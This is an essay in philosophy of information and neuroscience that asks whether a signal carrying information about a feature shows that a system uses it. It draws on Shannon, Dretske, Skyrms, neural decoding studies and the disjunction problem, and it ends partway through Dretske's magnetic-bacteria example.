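# Whether carrying information about a feature shows that a system uses that feature

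## What it is for a signal to carry information about a feature

A signal carries information about a feature of the world when the states of the signal depend on that feature. The number of rings in a tree's trunk depends on the tree's age, so a forester can work out the age by counting the rings. The tree itself makes no use of this information, because no part of it counts the rings or behaves differently depending on how many there are.

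A tree can carry information that it doesn't use, but brains and artificial neural networks are harder cases. A neuroscientist who finds that certain cells fire faster whenever an edge in view is vertical will often conclude that the brain represents the edge's orientation, or uses those cells to see it. Researchers who study artificial networks reason in the same way from patterns of activation. This inference is more reasonable for a brain than for a tree because parts of a brain respond to other parts, but those responses don't by themselves establish use. Use requires a consumer, a part of the system that responds to the signal through the properties that carry the information. How strongly carried information supports a claim of use depends partly on what "carrying information" means, and engineers and philosophers have meant different things by it.

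### Shannon's measure

The engineer Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948. It addressed the practical problem of taking a message selected in one place and reproducing it in another over a noisy line. Shannon treated the source as a set of possible messages, each with a probability, and measured the uncertainty about which one would be selected.

Take the throw of a die, the example in Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, where the philosopher Fred Dretske summarised his book of 1981. Six equally likely outcomes shrink to one, and the throw generates log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits. A fair coin generates 1 bit, and a choice among eight equal possibilities generates 3, because it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. Where the outcomes are not equally likely, the rarer ones generate more: an outcome with probability p generates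 log₂(1/p) bits. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (2003), imagines ten applicants for a job, nine from inside the company and one from outside. If all ten have the same chance, the choice of the outsider generates about 3.3 bits and the choice of some insider only 0.15. Entropy is the average of such figures, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s))

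For the job, this comes to 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. There is little uncertainty about whether an insider will get it.

Entropy concerns the source alone. Mutual information brings in the signal:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the source that remains after the signal arrives. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room. A lamp in this room lights for heads and stays dark for tails, but faulty wiring reverses it one time in ten. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. Afterwards, whether the lamp is lit or dark, one side of the coin has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Those are the odds in the job example, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the wiring reversed the lamp half the time, and 1 bit if the wiring reversed it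 every time, because anyone who knew about the fault could then tell with certainty how the coin landed.

The lamp carries information about the coin whether or not anyone looks at the lamp. Scarantino points out in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) that the quantity stays the same when source and signal are swapped, so the coin carries exactly as much information about the lamp as the lamp does about the coin.

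Mutual information is also an average over all the signals that might arrive, so Dretske thought it could not be what philosophers need. They want to know what one particular signal conveys, such as a footprint or a ring of the telephone. One can average how much information two messages carry, but there is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. Adams gives an example in which the amounts of information match but the contents differ. A committee picks Susan from eight equally likely candidates, which generates 3 bits. A clerk then enters one of eight equally likely names on the employment form, which also generates 3 bits, even if the clerk wrongly enters Tony.

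### Dretske's definition

Shannon's averages are built out of conditional probabilities, and Dretske went back to these to say what a single signal conveys. On his definition a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is an item at the source, F is a property it may have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if and only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. The condition on k alone excludes anything the receiver's knowledge already settles. Including k also explains how the same words can give two people different information. In Adams's example, two people hear that Vice President Cheney is not from Texas, but only the one who already knows that he comes from either Texas or Wyoming has the information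 that he is from Wyoming. Dretske believed that k could be eliminated by tracing it back through earlier signals to information that depended on no prior knowledge. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled out how to do this.

A probability of 1 is a strict requirement, and Dretske gave three arguments for it. For one of them, suppose that 0.9 were enough, and that a signal gave a probability of 0.91 that a ball is red and 0.91 that it is large. If the two are independent given the signal, the probability that the ball is both red and large is only 0.83. The signal would then carry the information that the ball is red and the information that it is large, but not the information that it is red and large, which Dretske found unacceptable.

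Setting the probability threshold below 1 also causes a problem for chains of signals. Dretske accepted what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy preserves the original. With a threshold of 0.9, this principle can fail. Each link in a chain can meet the threshold at 0.91, but two links may bring the probability down to 0.83, and ten may bring it below 0.4.

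His remaining argument relies on his definition of knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows from the mixture alone that the ball is red. Similarly, someone who holds one ticket in a million doesn't know before the draw that it will lose. Any threshold below 1 would count a signal as carrying information in cases where knowledge seems to be missing.

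This last argument matters only to someone who wants to base a theory of knowledge on information, as Dretske did. A neuroscientist who records from a cell usually does not. The arguments from conjunction and from chains are objections to setting a threshold, and it is not obvious that they apply to someone who speaks of degrees of information without setting one.

Another objection is that no real signal ever raises the probability of a feature to 1. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could drift, or a prankster could tamper with it. Dretske replied that such possibilities do not enter the calculation. An engineer measuring the noise in a channel holds the make-up of the channel fixed and considers only how other things vary. Dretske called this fixed background the channel conditions. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of molecules,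 which nobody counts as things for that purpose. He conceded that the choice of what to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. Whether a signal carries a piece of information therefore depends in part on what people are prepared to take for granted.

Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without Truth*, doubt that appealing to channel conditions lets ordinary signals meet the requirement of probability 1. Intact wiring may well count as a channel condition of a doorbell. The absence of children who ring and run away is harder to count as one, because such pranks are a normal hazard of owning a doorbell. They keep the probability of a visitor, given a ring, below 1.

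Dretske also required the dependence to be lawful. Suppose that by pure chance A dials B's number whenever C dials D's, so that D's telephone rings each time A makes a call. The ringing carries no information about A. Likewise, a thermometer reading 72°F carries information about its own room but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be 72°F too, because it would read the same if the neighbour's room were colder. Dretske's probabilities are therefore not observed frequencies, since he found no information in the telephone case even though the observed correlation is perfect. Experimenters have only frequencies to go on, so a correlation gives them evidence that a signal carries information, but that evidence may be misleading. Dretske later relaxed the lawfulness requirement. By 1988, Scarantino reports, he asked only that something, lawful or not, explain why the correlation persists.

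Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. If the probability of petrol given a gauge's reading is 1, there is petrol. A gauge stuck at half full above an empty tank fails to carry the information that there is petrol, rather than carrying false information. Dretske compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Representations, such as beliefs and maps, can be wrong, so representing a feature must involve more than carrying this sort of information about it. Dretske tried to explain what else is needed in his theory of belief, which appeals to learning.

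### Nested information

No signal carries just one piece of information. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. A signal can also carry information about several steps in a causal chain. The sound reaching a listener carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. By the xerox principle, the sound therefore carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske described the information about the button as nested in the information about the ringing.

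The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes a passage from Dretske's 1981 book in which he imagines a short circuit that occasionally sets off a doorbell when nobody is at the door. The sound then still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but it no longer carries any about the button, because only the information about the button depended on the link between button and bell. Dretske used this asymmetry to explain why people hear the bell and not the button.

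It does not explain why listeners hear the bell and not their own eardrums. Sound reaches the brain through the eardrum, so the listener's state also depends on the eardrum's vibration. Dretske's answer was that many different vibrations can lead to the same experience of a bell, so the experience carries information about the bell and not about any one vibration. Dan Ryder, commenting under the post, replied that the experience correlates at least as well with the disjunction "this vibration, or that one, or that other one" as it does with the bell. As far as information goes, Ryder seems to be right. The listener's state depends on the bell, the button and the long list of eardrum movements, and this dependence does not single out any of them as what the state is about. An experimenter who found that a listener's brain carries information about buttons would have learned very little about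 whether the brain uses that information.

### Information as a change in probability

Most signals that interest biologists make something more likely without guaranteeing it. Scarantino's examples include a vervet monkey's eagle call, a frown, tracks in the snow and the dance of a bee. Many philosophers have therefore dropped Dretske's requirement of certainty and require only that signals change probabilities. The best-known example is Brian Skyrms, who proposed measuring the information in a signal by how far the signal changes probabilities (Skyrms 2008, a draft of his book *Signals*). *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith 2012) explains that "changes" means only that the probability of a state given the signal differs from its probability without the signal, whether or not anyone's beliefs change.

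When the lamp is lit, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and log₂(0.9/0.5) is 0.85. The probability of tails falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and log₂(0.1/0.5) is −2.32. In the finished book of 2010, Skyrms took the list of these values, ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩, as the content of the signal. He measured the amount of information by their average, weighted by the new probabilities, which is 0.53 bits. (This equals the mutual information here because the dark lamp is just as informative as the lit one.) For Skyrms, content that can be expressed in a "that" clause is a special case, which arises when a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero.

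Godfrey-Smith is not convinced that this is the right content. A receiver who has to act needs to know the current odds, in this case nine to one for heads, and gains nothing from also learning how far they have moved. The problem with his alternative, a list of the final probabilities, is that a signal that changed no probabilities would still have content. He sees no need to choose between the two contents, and Scarantino's definition includes both.

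Scarantino and Piccinini state the weaker notion as a condition on single signals. A signal's being F carries natural information about an object's being G only if G is more probable given the signal than without it. Spots carry information about measles because patients with spots are more likely to have measles, even though mumps occasionally causes spots too. When children ring a doorbell and run off, the ring therefore carries information *about* a visitor's being at the door although there is no visitor. It carries the information *that* there is probably a visitor, but not *that* there is one. They point out that Dretske accepted something like this distinction. He wrote that information about a thing comes in degrees, and reserved his all-or-nothing condition for the information that it is F. So the disagreement is mainly about which notion explains cognition and behaviour. Here the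 graded notion has the better case, because animals survive by responding to reliable but imperfect correlations. An animal that fled only from sounds that guaranteed a predator would not survive long.

Skyrms also says that a signal contains misinformation when it raises the probability of a state other than the actual one, or lowers the probability of the actual one. The lamp does this when it lights for tails. But this is an error only in a weak sense, because nine to one for heads was the correct estimate for anyone who could see only the lamp.

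Without the requirement of certainty, the xerox principle no longer holds in general, because raising a probability is not transitive. Learning that a die shows 1 or 2 raises the probability that it shows 2 or 3 from a third to a half, and learning that it shows 2 or 3 raises the probability that it shows 3 or 4 by the same amount. Yet a throw of 1 or 2 rules out 3 or 4. A weaker form of the principle holds for chains like the doorbell's, where the sound depends on the button only through whether the bell rings. There the sound raises the probability that someone pressed the button, though usually by less than the ringing itself does.

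The weaker notion is also very easy to satisfy. A falling barometer raises the probability that the neighbours have taken in their washing, so it carries information about the washing. Finding this kind of information in a signal shows only a statistical dependence, and signals have many of those.

### Whether information needs a user

So far we have taken the probabilities as given, whoever receives the signal. Gilbert Harman objected to this in an early commentary on Dretske. A single event has a probability only as a member of some class of events, and every event belongs to many classes. For example, one ring of a doorbell is a ring at this house, a ring on a weekday afternoon, and a ring in a street full of children. The probability of a visitor may differ between these classes, and if it does, so does the information the ring carries. Philosophers of probability call this the reference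 class problem.

In *Consequences of a functional account of information*, Mann adopts a solution he finds in Scarantino and the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which the user of the signal determines the relevant class. For a rat that has learned to expect food after a bell, the class consists of the bells it heard while learning, because those encounters produced its present behaviour. This makes information relative to a user, roughly as weight is relative to a planet, but no less objective. Mann admits that some questions remain open, such as when the learning period starts and ends and which encounters during it count.

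Mann then makes the bolder claim that communication theory was already like this. He thinks philosophers have stretched Shannon's remark that the meaning of messages is irrelevant to the engineering problem. The engineer can ignore what the original message means, but the coded signal still stands for that message, and the engineer measures how well a decoder whose job is to reconstruct the message can do so. The user's purpose is more conspicuous when the receiver can tolerate some error. Rate-distortion theory, which covers such cases, gives the smallest number of bits that will suffice, but only once someone has specified how bad the errors are. Mann's biological example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a single-celled organism that crawls along a chemical gradient to join others of its kind when food runs short. Fine sensitivity to the gradient uses energy. How much sensitivity is worth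 having depends on how much harm the organism suffers by setting off at the wrong angle, and Mann concedes that nobody yet knows how steeply that harm rises as the error grows.

The argument about the consequences of errors is convincing for systems that people designed or evolution shaped to send and receive signals, but it may not cover every application of Shannon's formulas. One can compute the mutual information between the coin and the lamp from a table of joint frequencies without deciding what anyone wants the lamp for. Mann could answer that someone still had to choose which tosses to include in the table.

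If this view is right, carrying information and using it are more closely connected than Dretske's account suggests, since a stimulus carries information for an agent only if the agent is already set up to respond to it. But this does not make it any safer to infer use from laboratory measurements. As Mann notes, a signal between two cooperating organisms can also inform an eavesdropper, and a researcher with an electrode in a brain is in much the same position. The researcher chose the trials and the categories, so the number of bits measured is relative to the researcher. To calculate how much information the signal carries for the next cell, one would have to know what that cell responds to and how it came to respond that way.

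## Three ways in which carried information can go unused

Even in a very simple system, a consumer can respond to something other than what an experimenter measures. Let A and B be independent features of the world, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A signal has two parts, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ always equals A and x₂ always equals B. A consumer receives both parts and outputs the value of x₁.

The signal carries 1 bit about B, which is all there is to know about B, but the output carries none because it depends only on A. Measuring the signal alone, however precisely, would not reveal that the output doesn't depend on B.

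An experimenter might therefore compare x₂ with the output. Here the comparison correctly shows that the consumer does not use x₂, because the two agree only half of the time, as they would by chance. But features of the world are often correlated. Suppose A and B agree 90 per cent of the time. The output then matches both B and x₂ nine times out of ten, so it carries 0.53 bits about B, as much as the faulty lamp carried about the coin. Yet the consumer works as it did before, and flipping x₂ from outside never changes the output. The correlation between x₂ and the output comes entirely from the correlation between A and B.

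Someone who had recorded both parts could discover this without intervening, by looking only at the occasions when x₁ and x₂ differ, because the output follows x₁ on all of them. If A and B always agreed, there would be no such occasions, and only an intervention could show which part the output depends on. Someone who had recorded only x₂ would have no evidence that x₁ existed. A neuroscientist recording from a few hundred cells out of many millions is usually closer to this last situation.

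### Idle signals

In the example, x₂ is idle because it has no effect on the output. Brains may contain many signals like this. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) point out in *Decoding the Brain* that a region can carry information that reliably correlates with the information that guides a behaviour, even though the behaviour doesn't depend on that region's information.

*Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could happen with movement. Motor cortex, which helps produce movement, may send a copy of its commands to somatosensory cortex, which deals with touch and the position of the limbs. A decoder could then predict a movement from somatosensory cortex before the movement began, even though somatosensory cortex did nothing to cause it. The copy might still be useful for something else, such as distinguishing the feel of one's own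 movement from a push by somebody else. So a signal that is unused by one part of a system, or in one behaviour, may still be used in another.

One way to look for idle signals is to compare successes with errors. Suppose the consumer's job is to report B. It then errs on the one occasion in ten when A and B differ. x₂ matches B even then, whereas x₁ matches B only when the output is correct. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams and colleagues that found a similar pattern. People judged shapes in a brain scanner, and the researchers could decode each shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, a later area involved in seeing objects. Decoding from the later area worked when people answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly. Decoding from the early areas showed no such difference.

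The experiment is better evidence about which signal was closer to the decision than about whether the information in the early areas went unused, as x₂ did. The early areas send information to the later one, and an error could arise on the way. In that case the brain was using the early information but sometimes lost it.

### Effects through other properties

A signal can also have effects that don't depend on the information it carries. Suppose x₂ arrives as a tone, high when B is 1 and low when B is 0, and a different consumer opens a gate whenever it receives a tone. If someone silences the tone, the gate stays shut, so the tone makes a difference. But the gate opens whether the tone is high or low, so the information about B, which the pitch carries, has no effect on it.

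Something similar could happen in visual cortex, where the information about an edge's orientation lies largely in which cells are active. A cell that added up all the activity in a patch of cortex would respond only to the total, so it would not use the information about orientation.

For this reason, silencing a signal is a weak test of whether a consumer uses the information it carries. A better test changes only the property that carries the information, for example by raising the pitch of the tone without interrupting it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Use and usability* about frogs catching prey. A stroke, or random noise in the right part of the brain, might change whether a frog snaps, but not because of any information about prey. If an experimenter stimulated just the right neurons and the frog snapped at a worm that wasn't there, the effect would depend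 on what those neurons normally carry. In both cases brain activity causes a change in behaviour, so showing that it does is not enough to tell them apart.

### Correlated features

The consumer in the original example does respond to the property of x₁ that carries information about A, which is whether x₁ is 0 or 1. But when A and B agree 90 per cent of the time, the same property also carries 0.53 bits about B. Flipping x₁ doesn't show whether the consumer uses it for A or for B, because the output changes either way. The fact that x₁ carries more information about A doesn't show this either, because A may matter to the system only as a sign of B.

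Frogs are the standard example. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, responds to moving dark spots and that prey capture depends on it, but they still disagree about whether its activity represents food or small moving objects. Cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, raise the same difficulty. Such a cell may respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one at a certain angle. Its activity then carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small element of a texture.

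An experimenter can make some progress by presenting some of the features without the others. Frogs reportedly keep trying to catch cardboard cutouts with roughly the shape and movement of worms. This suggests that they respond to shape and movement rather than to anything else about worms, unless, as Baker and colleagues add, frogs process such unnatural objects by a different mechanism. Even a clear result would leave part of the question open. Frogs may respond this way only because small moving things were usually food for their ancestors, and philosophers disagree about whether that history makes food the feature the frog uses the signal for.

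### Why the amount of information does not settle the matter

Carrying a large amount of information about a feature is not a reliable sign of use. In the example, when A and B are correlated, x₂ carries 1 bit about B and x₁ only 0.53, so ranking the two parts by how much information they carry about B would put x₂, the idle part, first.

There is also a general result, which information theorists call the data processing inequality. Suppose that a later signal T depends on a source S only by way of an earlier signal R. Then

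I(S; T) ≤ I(S; R).

Processing R to get T can lose information about the source but can't add any. Someone who has R can do the same processing themselves, and so work out anything about the source that they could have worked out from T.

Light from a scene affects the visual areas of the brain only through the retina. Unless memories of earlier glimpses or the other senses add information, the retina's output during a single glimpse must therefore carry at least as much information about the scene as all the later visual areas together. Ritchie and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Cox as saying that the cells that carry signals out of the retina hold all the information on which vision can act. If the amount of information showed where the brain recognizes faces, the retina would be the best place to look. Glaser and colleagues note that a powerful enough decoder might well classify images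 from recordings of the retina, but that this would not make image classification the retina's purpose.

The inequality applies to everything an area receives, not to its cells one at a time. A later cell can combine the activity of many earlier cells, and so carry more information about an object than any one of them does. Measurements of single cells can therefore appear to contradict the inequality. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* estimated how much information single neurons carry about which object a rat is seeing, despite changes in the object's appearance, and found that the amount rose gradually from primary visual cortex to areas further along.

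### Format and explicit information

A small change to the two-part signal shows how this is possible. A and B are still independent and x₁ still equals A, but x₂ is now 0 when A and B agree and 1 when they differ. Neither part alone carries any information about B, but together they still carry the full bit, because anyone who sees both can work out B.

| A | B | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
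| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A consumer that copies only one of the parts gets no information about B. A slightly more capable consumer might multiply each part by a weight, add the results, and respond if the total passes a threshold, which is a common simple model of a neuron. Even with the best weights and threshold, this consumer gives the right answer in only three of the four cases. An intermediate stage could compute B from the two parts and pass it on as a single value. This adds no information about B, but it lets any later consumer get B by copying that value.

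The intermediate stage changes the information's format, meaning how the signal arranges it. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) argue in *Untangling invariant object recognition* that everyday object recognition is mainly a problem of format. They picture the retina's output as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for the activity of each output cell. Each view of Joe's face is a different point. As the face turns, moves or changes in size, the points trace out a curved surface, and the views of Sam's face trace out another. The two surfaces don't cross, so the retina's activity contains information about whose face it is. But the surfaces are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, so no flat boundary can separate them.

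Inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. DiCarlo and Cox report that simple linear classifiers could tell an object's category within 300 milliseconds from the firing of about 200 neurons there, even when the object's position and size varied. They chose linear classifiers, which separate categories with a flat boundary, because a single neuron could plausibly do the same. More powerful classifiers did little better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of primary visual cortex cells of the same size. This is a fair comparison of the format of the information in equal samples, but real primary visual cortex has far more than 200 cells, and a linear classifier using all of them could still succeed.

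Researchers often describe information in an easily read format as explicit. In an influential account, *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) ties explicitness to how quickly a system can access and use the information. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but most people would have to do some arithmetic to get the number from the phrase, unless they had memorised the powers of five. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees and depends on who or what is using the signal. Baker and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted file, which is usable to those who have the key. In that sense, a person's retina might even hold object identity in a format usable to that person, because their brain has the elaborate machinery needed to extract it.

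Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects to accounts like Kirsh's on the grounds that information can be accessible at a given time without being accessed at that time. A person may have knowledge stored in the connections between neurons while nothing in the brain is using it. Steiner would not call that knowledge explicit. He is right about the difference, however one defines "explicit". In the original example, x₂ gave the value of B in the plainest possible format, and the consumer still did not use it.

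### Used and usable

Baker and colleagues center their survey of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation on this difference. They ask whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. The answers can vary independently. A rat searching a maze for food may have cells from which a simple decoder could read the texture of the walls. The format is usable, but the rat has no use for the information unless it tries to climb out. The retina carries useful information about object identity, but in a format that a simple decoder can't read.

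A state may even carry useful information in a usable format and still go unused. Their example is a person judging the overall direction in which a field of dots is moving. The person's nervous system may carry task-relevant information about the directions of single dots and of various clusters, but perhaps only some of these states contribute to the judgement. Any others could have supported it but did not, so they belong in an account of how the brain might do the task rather than how it does it.

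They argue that different notions of representation suit different research, and they don't rank these notions or reserve the term for states in use. An engineer building a robotic arm for a paralysed patient needs brain signals that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain uses them. A theory of learning may need to include a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound, even though the phrase doesn't affect how they respond to speech until they learn its meaning. But explaining mistakes often requires knowing what the system does with its information. Someone wearing prism glasses may at first reach to the wrong side of a cup, because the glasses preserve the information about where the cup is but the wearer's brain responds as if the glasses weren't there.

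This is a good reason to tolerate different uses of the word "representation", but it doesn't justify switching between them in the middle of an argument. One can call x₂ a representation of B because it carries information about B in a readable form, but x₂ still contributes nothing to the output.

Baker and colleagues also found a hint that researchers think of representation in a stronger sense than the one they use in their papers. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which notion of representation they had in mind and which they worked with in print. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and others thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small, informal and limited to people who stopped at the poster.

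### The cost of an organised signal

The researchers who think in terms of use may often be right. Baker and colleagues themselves call it a reasonable assumption that a system probably uses information that is present, relevant and easy to decode, though they add that the assumption sometimes fails. The best argument for it is that processing information takes resources. Neurons use energy when they fire, the connections between them take up space, and untangling the retina's signals takes several stages of cortex. It would be surprising for evolution or learning to have built and maintained those stages if no consumer benefited from the result.

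The more often a similar signal would arise without being used, the less this argument supports use. In an invented example, someone starts with even odds that a consumer uses a certain signal. If a signal this well organised would appear in 80 per cent of cases with use and 10 per cent of cases without, finding it raises the odds of use to eight to one. If it would appear in 60 per cent of cases without use, the odds rise only to four to three.

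The argument is therefore strongest when the format took work to produce, when earlier signals lacked it, and when nothing else explains why it is there. It is also evidence against the possibility that the consumer responds only to a signal's presence, since the work of organising the signal would then be wasted. It can't show which of two correlated features the consumer uses, because x₁ takes the same work to produce whether the consumer uses it for A or for B. Some of that work may also serve later learning, as with the memorised phrase, so an organised signal can be worth having before anything uses it.

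By-products are a more serious problem. x₁ carries information about B as a by-product of carrying information about A, and a convenient format can be a by-product too. DiCarlo and Cox show with simulated neurons that a population can make faces easy to tell apart and also make the angle of each face easy to read. They regard this as an advantage, since the same cells could then support other tasks. But if the brain maintains such a population to recognise faces, the resources it devotes to those cells are no evidence that anything reads the angle.

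The argument that a system wouldn't spend resources carrying information it doesn't use is even weaker for artificial networks, where computing a layer usually takes the same effort whatever information its values carry. Baker and colleagues mention an image-recognition network trained only to sort objects into categories. Linear decoders could read an object's pose from the intermediate layers, though not from the input or the output. The later layers may use the pose to work out the category, or the pose may become readable as a side effect of steps that help determine the category in some other way. The decoders would succeed in either case. Finding out which is true would require changing the pose signal in those layers and checking whether the network still sorted the objects correctly.

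## Dretske's account of how information comes to be used

Designing an experiment to test whether a system uses a signal requires some idea of what using a signal means. Dretske worked on that question throughout the 1980s. He never thought that carrying information was enough to count as using it. Voltmeters and radios carry information too, and he thought people differ from them in what they do with it. He gave a first account in his 1981 book, then revised it in a 1986 paper and again in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

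### Information as a cause

Dretske's definition of knowledge requires information to cause or sustain a belief. This sounds odd, because information is a dependence between a signal and a feature, and a dependence doesn't itself cause anything. Dretske explained that information causes a belief when the properties of the signal that carry the information produce the belief.

Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern carries the information that she has arrived, but the loudness doesn't, because anyone might knock that loudly. If the pattern makes the listener believe that his friend is at the door, the information has caused his belief. The same knocks may frighten a fly, rattle the windows and disturb the people upstairs. Any knocking about that loud would have done the same, so the information caused none of these effects.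 The fly reacts whatever the pattern of knocks, just as the consumer opened a gate for any tone, high or low.

A listener is like the fly if he would have taken any knocking for his friend's. When she knocks, he forms a true belief that she has arrived, but the pattern of her knocks played no part in causing it. On Dretske's definition he doesn't know that she has arrived, assuming somebody else could have been knocking.

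Dretske accepted that in simple cases, such as a pattern of knocks, a signal's physical properties can explain its effect and talk of information adds nothing. He thought it becomes useful when many physically different signals have the same effect. For example, a driver stops because she can see that she is almost out of petrol. The light reaching her eye from the fuel gauge varies with the angle, the distance and the time of day, but it carries the same information about the tank in each case, and she would have stopped in all of them.

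This condition rules out signals that have no effect, and effects caused by properties of the signal that don't carry the information. It is less help in distinguishing between correlated features. For example, the same properties of the knocks that carry the information that the friend is at the door also carry the information that she has left her own house.

### Digitalisation

Dretske next asked how a system gets from a signal full of nested information to a belief with one content. He answered that the system discards the rest of the information.

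Dretske held that when someone glances around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view, their experience contains the information that there are 28 people. But they won't believe that there are 28 unless they count them. He called the coding of information in experience analog and the coding in belief digital. A state carries a piece of information in digital form if that is the most specific information it carries about the thing, and in analog form if it also carries more specific information. This differs from the usual contrast between continuous and discrete. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple in analog form, because it also shows the apple's colour and size and the orange next to it. The sentence "That is an apple" carries the information in digital form, without those details.

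Digitalisation is the step from analogue to digital coding. A program that recognises the letter A has to give the same output for large and small, red and black, upright and slanted As, so it has to discard information about size, colour and slant. Dretske said that if it passed along everything it received, it would be a sophisticated transducer and would recognise nothing. He also claimed that nothing cognitive has happened until a system deletes information.

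Digitalising information requires more than making it easy to read. DiCarlo and Cox's simulated neurons made both a face's identity and its angle easy to read, so they had digitalised neither. A later cell that responded in the same way to one face at every angle would come closer. Finding such a cell would be some evidence of use, because it would show that the system had selected identity over angle. But the cell's output could still have no effect on the rest of the system, and Dretske also required beliefs to help steer behaviour.

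### What learning is supposed to fix

Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so he still had to explain how a belief can be false. Anyone who explains content in terms of information has to solve this problem of misrepresentation.

Dretske used a map as his model. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless map-maker puts a blue patch in a desert, the patch still means water, and the map is wrong. Nobody assigns brain structures the job of carrying information, but Dretske thought that they acquire a similar job through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her, until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. Later she sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has set off a structure that training developed to carry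 information about birds, so she has a false belief.

Training has to pick out one feature, but features occur together. When a child learns the word "water", every sample she sees contains oxygen atoms as a matter of natural law, so every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. To show that she hasn't learned to recognise oxygen, Dretske proposed testing her with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust and air. She won't call them water, so the properties of the signal that make her respond aren't ones that carry information about oxygen in general. This test applies the condition from the knocks example to what the child learned.

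The test is a good one, and an experimenter can carry it out, but it separates features only as finely as the child's responses do. If she would also call gin "water", the same reasoning implies that her concept covers clear liquids. Dretske allowed for this, saying that she may be responding to water "or some approximation thereto", which later experience can refine. But then it is unclear whether she is wrong to call gin "water".

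### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this worry into a general objection in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), which criticized a family of causal theories developed at the University of Wisconsin, where Dretske taught. Suppose that whatever causes a belief is also what makes it true. Nothing can cause a belief unless it exists or happens. So whenever the belief occurs, the condition that would make it true holds, and false belief is impossible.

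Dretske thought he had avoided this by separating the learning period from what comes after. In a passage that Fodor quotes, he says that teachers make sure the signals are strong enough to deliver the information while someone is learning. That fixes the content of the structure the signals set off. Afterwards, a weaker signal can set off the same structure without carrying the information, and then the content is false.

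Suppose a child learns to recognise horses in good light, and one night a cow in the dark sets off her horse structure. Dretske would say that she mistakes the cow for a horse. Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from later use. His deeper objection would stand even if there were such a line. The child would have responded in the same way to a cow in the dark during her training, and it is only an accident that she wasn't shown one. So even then the structure depended on the presence of a horse or a cow in the dark. Dretske could not ignore what would have happened, because he had insisted that information rests on lawful dependence. By his own standards, the structure's content seems to be "horse or cow in the dark", so the child is not mistaken about the cow.

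Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the alternative meaning contains an "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fodor's paper with the best-known form of the problem and gives a starker example. If a blow to the head can activate someone's dog structure, we need to explain why the structure means dog and not dog-or-blow-to-the-head.

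Dretske could have said that good light was a channel condition, part of the fixed background. Given good light, the structure does guarantee a horse. It is hard, though, to explain why good light belongs to the background without relying on the answer one wants. The teacher chose good light because she wanted the child to learn about horses, but a theory of how anyone comes to have thoughts about horses can't start by assuming that the teacher already has them.

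### The magnetic bacteria

By 1986 Dretske was relying on functions, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A stopped clock still has the function of telling the time. His example was a kind of bacterium that lives in northern waters and contains magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line it up with the earth's magnetic field. Swimming towards magnetic north takes it down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill it. One can therefore say that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free water is. As Feser (2010) presents the example, they still mean that such water lies in the direction they point, even when someone holds a bar magnet nearby and there is none that way. The bacterium follows the magnet and dies, so misrepresentation seems to occur in nature.

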